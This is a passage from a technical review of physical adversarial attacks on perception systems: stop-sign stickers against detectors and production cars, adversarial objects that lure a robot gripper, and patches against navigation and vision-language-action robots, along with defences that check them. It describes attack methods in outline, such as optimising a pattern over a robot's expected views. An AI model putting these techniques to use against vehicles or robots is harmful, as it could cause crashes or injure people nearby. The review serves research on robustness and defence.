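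However, Eykholt's team cropped each frame to the sign by hand before classifying it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017) that this removed much of the effect of motion. Cropping to the edges of a sign and resizing to 32 by 32 pixels makes a distant sign and a near one look much alike. A detector has to find the sign first, and the box it draws is never quite accurate, so the pattern appears at a slightly different position and scale each time. When Lu's team ran two standard detectors on the drive-by videos, both found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

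The objection was correct about those signs, but it did not hold for long. By December 2017, three of its four authors, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, had made patterns that fooled the same two types of detector, including patterns on physical objects. They noted in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that this took large changes to the image. Eykholt and most of his co-authors also attacked detectors, and in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), their posters and stickers prevented YOLO from finding a stop sign in at least 85% of indoor video frames.

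Motion therefore protects against patterns made for a single view, but not reliably against patterns made for a range of views. The EAD ablation later gave the same result for random camera movement in simulation.

### Were there better views to choose?

None of these experiments included a policy for choosing views, but their results can show whether a good view was available. Eykholt's team also photographed each altered stop sign from 15 fixed positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The table shows the number of positions for each of the classifier's top answers.

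| Altered stop sign | Attacker's speed limit | Another wrong sign | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster, first classifier | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstract stickers, first classifier | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Graffiti-style stickers, first classifier | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Abstract stickers, second classifier | 12 | 1 | 2 |

When the camera was 15 degrees to the side, the stickers failed to fool the second classifier, which gave "stop" a probability of 75% at 10 feet and 90% at 15 feet. From straight ahead at the same distances, it gave the wrong answer with 98% confidence. At 10 feet, a camera would have to move only about 80 centimetres to get from the head-on view to the angled one.

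A policy that had learned where such patterns tend to fail could make that movement. But the system would also have to give more weight to the two good views than to the 12 classified as a speed limit, many of them with higher confidence. A majority vote or a plain average would still give the wrong answer. EAD's learned fusion is meant to solve this problem.

For the first two signs in the table, the classifier's top label was wrong from every position, so choosing among these 15 views could not have helped a system that uses only that label. Fusing the views might still have helped, because some of them contained evidence for the correct answer. For example, from 5 feet away and 15 degrees to the side, the classifier gave the sign with abstract stickers 39% for the speed limit and 30% for "stop".

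The 3D-printed objects allow a rough estimate of what random movement would achieve. If a share $q$ of all views gives the right answer, the chance of getting at least one such view in $n$ random, independent tries is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

For the turtle, with $q = 0.02$, the chance of finding at least one good view is 8% with EAD's four views and 28% with REIN-EAD's 16. For the baseball, with $q = 0.10$, it is 34% and 81%. A learned policy could do better if the good views cluster around recognisable angles. In either case, the system still has to identify which view to trust after finding a good one.

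### From misread frames to missed stops

Early physical tests usually measured success by the share of video frames in which the detector made a mistake. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), which introduced the SIB attack later used against EAD, scored its indoor, outdoor and road tests this way. However, a car's tracking software combines detections across frames, and the car only needs to detect a stop sign early enough to brake.

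Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether misread frames lead to driving errors. They printed full-size stop signs carrying three published attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then used these detection rates in a driving simulator, where a complete driving system tracked the sign, planned the stop and controlled the brakes.

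The most effective attack had an average success rate of 71.2% on single frames. But with the standard settings, the car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph in the tests where it reliably stopped for an unaltered sign.

That average is misleading because it gives equal weight to nine distance ranges. In the five furthest ranges, beyond 20 metres, the detector did not find an unaltered sign either, so the attack's success rate of nearly 100% there is little evidence that it worked. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The attack had a real effect only within 10 metres, which is too late to prevent a car at normal speed from braking.

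Other attacks did work at useful distances, but not consistently enough to defeat the tracker. A typical tracker drops an object only after several consecutive frames without a detection. If the detector finds the sign in a share $d$ of frames and the misses are independent, as in this simulation, the chance of missing it in $R$ given frames in a row is

$$(1-d)^R$$

Under the SIB attack, the YOLOv3 detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before the braking point at 30 mph. At that rate, the chance of six consecutive misses is less than one in a million. If the attack succeeded in 98% of frames, the chance would be 89%. Even a short memory can therefore correct occasional errors, but it offers little protection against a pattern that works in almost every frame.

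Wang's team then designed attacks with the whole driving system in mind. First, they calculated how often a camera sees the sign at each size. The apparent size $s$ is inversely proportional to the distance, so a car at constant speed records frames in proportion to

$$p(s) \propto \frac{1}{s^2}$$

Most frames show a small, distant sign, but earlier attackers had prepared for all sizes equally. The team optimised the pattern only for distances between the point where the detector first finds the sign and the last point where the car can still brake in time.

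These changes raised the share of runs with a violation from zero to an average of about 70%. The rate varied with the detector and speed, from 10% for YOLOv5 at 25 mph to 100%. A slower car can brake later, so it can still use close views in which the detector finds the sign. The attack was most successful at 35 mph, when the car had to decide from further away.

The car's settings also affected the results. One older attack caused violations in up to half of the runs at 35 mph when the simulated car braked gently, and in none when it braked hard. An older adversarial T-shirt caused the car to hit a pedestrian in about 47% of runs on average, and the improved T-shirt raised the collision rate to 82%. The finding that earlier attacks had no effect on driving therefore applies only to the stop-sign attacks under standard settings.

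An attacker has a large advantage against a car on a road, because the camera's future views are easy to predict. The attacker can ignore most angles and concentrate on a short stretch of one lane. If the camera could also move sideways freely, the attacker would have to cover more views, which generally requires a stronger pattern.

### Commercial cars that remember signs

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of real production cars, also led by Ningfei Wang. The team borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years and drove them at 5 mph past printed signs on the roof of a car park. All the attacks tried to hide either a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. The team had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the patterns on two public detectors and relied on the attacks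 transferring to the cars.

Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, 28 failed in all three attempts. The other two succeeded every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the papers that introduced the attacks. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving. Results from one model of car do not carry over to all the others.

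Wang's team suspected that memory was one reason for the low success rate. To test this, they parked each car, displayed an ordinary sign in front of it for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds. A tracker normally keeps an object for less than three seconds, but these cars stored the sign with its location and cleared it only after passing that point.

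This kind of memory has opposite effects on attacks that hide a sign and attacks that invent one. To hide a sign, the attacker has to prevent every detection during the approach, since a single one is enough for the car to remember it. To invent a sign, the attacker needs only one false detection. Suppose that the approach consists of $m$ stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and that the attack succeeds in stretch $j$ with probability $f_j$. The paper's two measures of success are then, in slightly simplified form,

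$$P(\text{hidden}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P(\text{invented}) = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

With five stretches and the same probability in each, the results are:

| Success in one stretch | Sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.999% |

An attack that works half the time is therefore almost useless for hiding a sign but almost certain to make the detector report one that isn't there. When Wang's team applied the full formulas to printed signs and public detectors, the success rate of the SIB attack's hiding version fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, even though the attacker had full access to the detector's weights. The version that creates a false sign succeeded only about a third as often on single frames, but its rate rose to 87.6%.

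These figures probably exaggerate the effect of memory. The formulas treat the stretches as independent, but the same printed pattern is in view throughout, so its successes and failures are likely to be correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, an attack with a 50% success rate would succeed in half of the approaches, whether it hides a sign or invents one. The true rates should lie between 50% and the two extreme figures in the table. Wang's team did not test invented signs on the four cars, so the argument about them depends on the model and on tests with public detectors.

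The road tests do not prove that memory stopped the hiding attacks. The only car that was fooled had this memory, and the one car without it was never fooled. Most of the attacks could have failed simply because they transferred poorly from the public detectors to the cars. A clearer test would use the same detector with its memory switched on and off, which is difficult with a closed commercial system.

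The success of attacks that change one sign into another, such as Eykholt's stop sign that is read as a speed limit, also depends on how the car handles successive readings. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work at a distance, where the sign looks small. If a later reading of a speed limit replaces an earlier one, the result depends on the closest views. The second design would suit an agent that moves in for a better look, because a good view can correct a bad one.

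EAD's memory is closer to the second design, because its learned fusion lets a later view outweigh an early mistake. The memory in these cars seems to work more like a switch that a single detection turns on. This is a sensible precaution against missing a stop sign, and it would make active perception very effective against hiding attacks, because one good view would be enough. But if an attack made the car detect a sign that isn't there, even a well-chosen later view would not help unless the software let it cancel the earlier detection.

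### A patch designed for one photograph

Newer attacks can also be tailored to a particular scene. *MAGIC* (Xing, Chung and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses a language model that can process images to design such patches. The patch is meant to look like abstract art to people and like a stop sign to a detector. One part of the system writes a prompt for an image generator, another chooses where to put the patch, and a third checks the result and requests changes if the detector isn't fooled or the patch looks out of place.

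In digital tests on six street scenes, 79% to 91% of the patches fooled the detector, averaged over three detectors. In a much smaller physical test, Xing's team printed patches for a bus bay and a road beside a college, put them up and photographed them. All of these patches fooled YOLOv10, which had been the hardest detector to fool in the team's preliminary tests, but the detectors were generally less confident than in the digital tests. The main paper shows photographs of these results but gives no physical success rate.

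*MAGIC* concerns driving, but the team ran this test with photographs, not while driving. They took each photograph so that the patch appeared at the size in the system's plan. This gives the attacker control over the view, whereas active perception gives that control to the defender.

Changing the view could affect whether a patch works. Before building their system, Xing and colleagues took patches from an earlier attack and pasted them into different scenes. The detector identified one patch as a stop sign with 80% confidence in one scene but did not respond to it at all in another. Small patches were also sensitive to their position in the picture. A moving camera changes the background and the patch's position and size, so some views of a *MAGIC* patch may well fail. But if a car stores every sign it detects, the patch needs to work only for the second or so that the car takes to store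 it.

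## Are robots protected when they move for their own tasks?

The movements a robot makes for its own tasks weaken flat patches but don't reliably protect it. A robot arm with a wrist camera gets a new view with every movement, as does a robot driving through a house to look for a television. Their views vary more than those of a car that stays in its lane. Even so, attackers who prepared for the robot's movements made it fail in most simulated trials, and in about two thirds of trials in a physical test with a wrist camera.

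### Moving to work and moving to look

EAD moves its camera to answer a question about the scene, whereas a working robot moves to reach, grasp or carry something and gets new views as a by-product. REIN-EAD rewards its policy for movements that lead to better predictions. Developers usually train a robot arm to reach a goal or copy human demonstrations, which does little to encourage inspection of anything suspicious.

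*ActiveArena* (2026), a simulated test for a two-armed humanoid robot, makes a similar distinction for every frame. It labels a frame "search" if the robot is acquiring missing evidence, "anchor" if it is establishing or returning to a view that contains the evidence, and "action" if it is handling objects or uncovering something hidden. *Act, Sense, Act* (2026) observes that most of the recent robots that learn camera movement from demonstrations treat it as an extension of head position rather than a way to resolve uncertainty.

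Mistakes also have different consequences for a working robot. If it misreads the scene, it moves the wrong way and takes its next picture from the wrong place, whereas EAD's camera stays within a narrow range around the face regardless of the patch.

Suppose a gripper has to pick up a can, and its wrist camera sees 35 degrees to either side. The can is 20 degrees to the left, a box with a patch is 20 degrees to the right, and the gripper turns 10 degrees per step.

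| Movement | Can | Patched box |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20° left | 20° right |
| Two correct steps | straight ahead | 40° right, out of view |
| Two wrong steps | 40° left, out of view | straight ahead |

After two correct steps, the patch can no longer influence the robot. After two wrong ones, the camera points at the patch and the can has disappeared. If the patch causes a wrong step with probability $p$ whenever both objects are in view, the chance that the gripper loses sight of the can first is

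$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

This is 16% for $p = 30\%$, 69% for $p = 60\%$ and 94% for $p = 80\%$. Motion therefore makes a weak patch less likely to succeed and a strong one more likely. The formula treats the steps as independent. If the patch worked either in every view or in none, the chance would be $p$.

### A solid object that stays in view

*Beyond the Patch*, by Chanmi Lee and others, describes an attack that exploits this loop. The robot's neural network turns each wrist-camera picture directly into a movement. Lee's team used PPO, the algorithm behind REIN-EAD's policy, to train the robot to reach a can of tomato soup. The attacker puts a mustard bottle with adversarial surface colours nearby.

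The search for the colours repeats four steps:

1. Choose starting positions from which the robot would normally succeed.
2. Let the robot move for ten steps with the current colours on the bottle, and record what the camera sees.
3. Measure how far each movement is from one that would point the gripper at the bottle and bring it closer. Also measure how strongly the network's output depends on the bottle and on the can.
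4. Adjust the colours to draw the gripper and the network's attention towards the bottle.

Lee's method is expectation over transformation, but with views sampled from the places where the attacked robot goes. It took 10,000 rounds, or about five hours on one graphics card. The averaging attack on EAD sampled random movements and ignored the policy, so Lee's method would be a useful model for a stronger test of EAD.

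The search also has to account for distance, because a wrist camera captures only coarse patterns from far away and fine detail from close up. Lee's team started the search with distant views and gradually moved to nearer ones. The gripper moved toward the finished bottle in 80.4% of simulated runs, compared with 73.7% when the search mixed all distances from the start.

To measure the advantage of a solid object over a flat patch, the team optimised a patch on the top of a thin slab in the same way. The table gives percentages of 500 simulated runs per setting. "Redirected" means the robot went to the attacker's object, and "failed" means it did not reach its goal.

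| Viewing angle | Flat, redirected | Solid, redirected | Flat, failed | Solid, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.0 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 |
| 20–30° | 54.8 | 62.0 | 66.8 | 77.0 |
| 40–50° | 31.0 | 60.0 | 56.6 | 70.0 |
| 60–70° | 15.0 | 40.0 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| 70–90° | 10.6 | 34.2 | 44.2 | 56.6 |

Seen at an angle, the flat patch loses its effect faster than it loses apparent area. At 45 degrees, it keeps 71% of its head-on apparent area but redirects the robot only 42% as often. The angle also distorts the pattern, which probably weakens the patch further.

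An oblique view is much better at preventing the attacker's chosen error than at protecting the robot's task. Beyond 70 degrees, the flat patch rarely draws the robot towards it, but the robot still fails in 44% of runs. Similarly, large patches in the face tests made dodging much easier than impersonation.

Lee's team also tried colours meant only to make the robot's movements as wrong as possible, without drawing it towards the bottle. The robot then failed in 15% of runs, compared with 82% for the full attack. The team attributes this to the bottle soon leaving the picture, after which the robot recovers. That fits the loop above, but the alternative colours changed the robot's individual movements by less than a tenth as much as the full attack did, even though they were meant to maximise this change. Pictures without the bottle may explain part of the gap, but the search may also have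 failed to find good colours.

For the physical test, the team put printed patterns on a cube and a cylinder and used a Fetch robot with a camera on its wrist. The team ran 30 trials with each object in each of two settings. The gripper went to the adversarial object in 71 of the 120 trials and failed to reach its goal in 82. In simulation, the same objects caused failure in 81% to 85% of runs. The physical attack still caused failure in 50% to 60% of trials when the object moved during the task or when other items hid 40% to 70% of it.

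This is the most direct physical evidence on a moving robot camera, and it counts against the idea that ordinary motion is enough. However, the published results do not include a comparison with a plain cube or cylinder, so some of the failures may be ordinary mistakes. Lee's team did not test any defence.

### Robots that search a house

Attacks on simulated agents that move through buildings are older. In *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020), an agent starts in a virtual house, finds its way to an object and answers a question, such as which room the chessboard is in. Instead of adding patches, the attacker makes faint changes, of at most 32 of 255 colour levels, to the surfaces of several objects, including some that help to identify the room, such as a sofa and a laptop.

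Liu's team computed which earlier views contributed most to the agent's answer, then altered the objects visible in the top three. When the agent started ten steps from its target, its accuracy fell from 50.2% to 6.2%. MeshAdv, the attack later used to test REIN-EAD, does not use the agent's history of views and left accuracy at 16.1%.

Different routes gave little protection. Agents that started from other rooms and locations in the same altered scene had an accuracy of 8.2%, compared with 6.1% from the original starting points. They collected new views but were still looking at altered objects.

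A second version of the attack was designed to make the agent stop early, before it could collect more views. On the 50-step tasks, the agent normally ended 1.86 metres closer to its target than it began. Under attack, it ended only 0.10 metres closer on those tasks and 0.39 metres further away on the 30-step tasks. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 5.7% to 23.6% on a separate set of 110 questions.

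*Safety of Embodied Navigation* notes that changing viewpoints and complex surroundings limited early attacks on navigation in realistic settings. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, tried to overcome this with a partly transparent patch on the object the robot is looking for. They placed virtual cameras in circles around the object, kept the views in which the detector found it, and optimised the patch over 20 of those views.

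On a television, the detector missed the target in 98.35% of the tested views. A patch optimised for a single view caused misses in 74.38%, and without any patch the rate was 19.01%. (The paper says that 100 unseen views were tested, but these percentages fit 121, so the figures may include the views used in the search.)

Yet the robot still found the television in 60% of its runs, compared with 100% without the patch. One explanation is that a searching robot takes many pictures and may need only a few detections. If the robot had an independent 1.65% chance of detecting the television in each view, it would need about 55 views for a 60% chance of detecting it at least once.

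The other explanation, less favourable to the robot, is that the patch may have worked less well in the program used for testing. Chen's team optimised the patch in one rendering program and ran the navigation tests in another, Habitat, which doesn't support transparent materials. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Across six kinds of object, success fell from 94.85% to 72.46%. The samples were probably small, since several percentages, such as 93.75%, cannot come from the stated 100 runs. All the tests were simulated.

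Robots can succeed by moving until they happen to get a good view, but they take longer routes. Chen and colleagues report a score that multiplies each success by the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the actual route. For the television, this score fell from 63.0% to 14.8%. Dividing by the success rates gives average ratios of 0.63 and 0.25, so a successful robot's route grew from roughly 1.6 times the shortest length to about four times.

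### Robots that follow written instructions

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network, usually built on a large language model, that takes camera pictures and a written instruction and outputs movements. OpenVLA, a public example, outputs seven numbers at each step: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it.

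*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) optimised patches to push these numbers as far as possible from their correct values. In simulation, the patches raised the average failure rate from 23.5% to 100%. A patch of random noise raised it only to 28.3%, so the failures came mostly from the optimised pattern rather than from covering part of the picture. The optimised patches also got past most of the four existing defences the team tried.

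The team then tested printed patches on a real arm in 100 trials of grasping, placing and handling objects. The attack succeeded in just over 43% of them. The arm moved, but its only camera was a webcam in a fixed position, so a stationary patch looked the same in every frame except when the arm passed in front of it. Changing viewpoints therefore can't explain the lower physical success rate. Differences in printing and lighting are more likely causes.

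Other robots combine a fixed camera with one on the wrist. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) attacked both cameras with a single flat patch, 25 centimetres square, on the surface beneath an object the robot has to handle. During optimisation, they computed how the patch would look from each camera and which parts the objects and the arm would hide. Because the patch is under the object, the robot has to move its wrist camera towards it to do the task.

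The attackers had access to one robot model, FastWAM, and their optimised patch cut its success rate in simulation from 95.5% to 32.5%. More than half of that drop came from the presence of an unfamiliar square in the scene, since a random pattern of the same size lowered success to 62.3%. The effect of the optimisation is clearer for LaWAM, a model the attackers did not use in their search. Its success rate was 99.0% without a patch, 92.3% with the random pattern and about 37% with the optimised one. A second, moving camera evidently does not protect the robot when the attacker has prepared for both cameras.

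*Tex3D* (2026) extends this kind of attack to the surfaces of solid objects. It optimises the texture for consistency over time and reports high failure rates for four vision-language-action models in simulation.

### Defences that leave the camera where it is

As of December 2026, no published defence for these robots appears to move the camera to check a suspected patch. The new defences work on the pictures the robot takes while doing its task.

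*RECLAIM* uses the robot's known shape and joint positions to find image regions outside the arm that receive a lot of the model's attention. It tries several edits to these regions, such as blurring or filling them in, and keeps one that reduces the attention and leaves the model with a clear choice of movement. In simulation, it raised OpenVLA's success rate under attack from 0% to 52.9%, compared with 68.8% without an attack or defence.

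This result depended on memory. *RECLAIM* normally keeps an edit for up to 20 steps and remembers earlier ones. Without this memory, the system had to choose afresh at every step, and success fell to 4.2%. The defence may also interfere with long tasks when there is no attack. Success on those tasks fell from 50% to 30%, but this was a difference of only four runs out of 20.

Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use evidence that a printed patch cannot change. A robot has sensors in its joints, so it knows where its arm is without looking. Their method compares this position with the places in the picture that look like a robot to the vision model:

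$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is region $k$'s share of the total resemblance to a robot, and $d_k$ is the region's distance from the nearest region where the arm should appear. If 75% of the resemblance lies on the real arm and 25% on a patch eight grid squares away, $D$ is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 64} = 4$ squares. A high $D$ triggers an alarm, and the method then blocks the regions that contribute most to $D$.

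A real robot arm put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. The defence detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials and raised the number of successes to 16. That improvement is too large to be chance, but it comes from one task and one patch.

The paper also tests an adaptive attack that includes $D$ in its objective. Patches that kept $D$ low did little more harm than random noise, while more harmful ones set off the alarm. This is encouraging, but the test covered only variants of one attack on one set of simulated tasks. The paper acknowledges that the defence can miss a patch that changes how the model sees an object without affecting how it sees the arm. Lee's mustard bottle might be such a case, especially since a wrist camera may show little of the arm.

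*CertVLA* (2026) offers a guarantee against patches and textures within stated limits. It masks parts of the picture and compares the resulting movements. Any movement it certifies is close to one computed with the attacked area erased. According to Wang, Li and Xu, it takes a lot of computation because it runs the robot model repeatedly.

### What a second look would cost

Robots do look again when nobody is attacking them. In *WB-RSI* (2026), a humanoid turned its waist to aim the camera on its torso and confirmed the positions of 14 or 15 out of 20 targets, depending on the AI model that controlled it. When it could not control its viewpoint, it confirmed none, because every target started outside the camera's view. The result shows that a current robot can make deliberate looking movements, but does not show whether they protect it against patches.

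The extra time depends on how the robot plans its views. *DiNBV-Grasp* (2026) reports 22 to 30 seconds for older methods that plan views from the scene's geometry. Its own method used an average of 2.9 views in cluttered real scenes and succeeded in 26 of 50 grasps. After choosing a first view, the method collects more pictures while the arm approaches the object and uses the best one to plan the final grasp. A defence could also use pictures taken during the approach, because they need no detour. But they would all come from the approach path, which an attacker may be able to predict.

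One extra view may provide much of the benefit. *GCNGrasp-VP* (2026), which plans how to grasp a tool by the right part, made nearly its best predictions after one change of view. A third view sometimes made them slightly worse, perhaps because combining the pictures added noise. *A General One-Shot Multimodal Active Perception Framework for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also limits the robot to one new view, because repeated adjustments take time, add motion and require more positions that the arm can safely reach. Both papers deal with poor views rather than attacks, however, and one extra view may not be enough against a patch designed to work from many angles.

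Suppose a robot needs 20 seconds to pick up and pack an item, and a second look adds three. Looking twice at every item would reduce its output by 13%. If an alarm triggered the second look for only 5% of items, the average delay would be 0.15 seconds and the loss less than 1%. The detector that raises the alarm would also have to be fast. *RECLAIM* re-evaluates its edits every 20 steps and takes 5.9 seconds each time, which is longer than many camera movements take.

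None of these papers measures the energy used by an extra look, but it is probably small. An arm that draws 200 watts while moving would use 600 joules in three seconds, so 1,000 extra looks would take about 0.17 kilowatt-hours. This would hardly matter for a factory robot on mains power, but it could reduce how long a small battery-powered robot can work each day.

The safety risk of a second look is harder to estimate, and the papers give no figures for it either. A camera on a wrist can't look sideways without moving the arm, which might hit something or spill what it is carrying. A camera on a separate neck avoids most of this risk. A second look is safest before the robot touches anything, because halfway through a task it may be holding a hot pan or supporting a person. But Wang, Han and colleagues saw the arm they attacked make erratic movements that could injure someone nearby, so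 continuing without a check is risky too.

A robot also has to decide when another look is worth the trouble. *Imagine then Verify* (2026), a grasping method for cluttered scenes, chooses the view $v$ with the highest value of

$$\Delta H(v) + \bar q(v) - w\,c(v)$$

where $\Delta H$ is the expected reduction in uncertainty about which part to grasp, $\bar q$ is how well the view would verify that part, and $c$ is the cost of moving, with weight $w$. The robot stops looking once it has verified the part sufficiently.

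A patch could exploit the first term by making the robot confident in a wrong prediction. The robot would then estimate that another view would remove very little uncertainty, and even a small movement penalty may outweigh that benefit. The verification term might still send the camera to a new position, but it relies on depth measurements agreeing between views, and a patch on a real object doesn't disturb that agreement.
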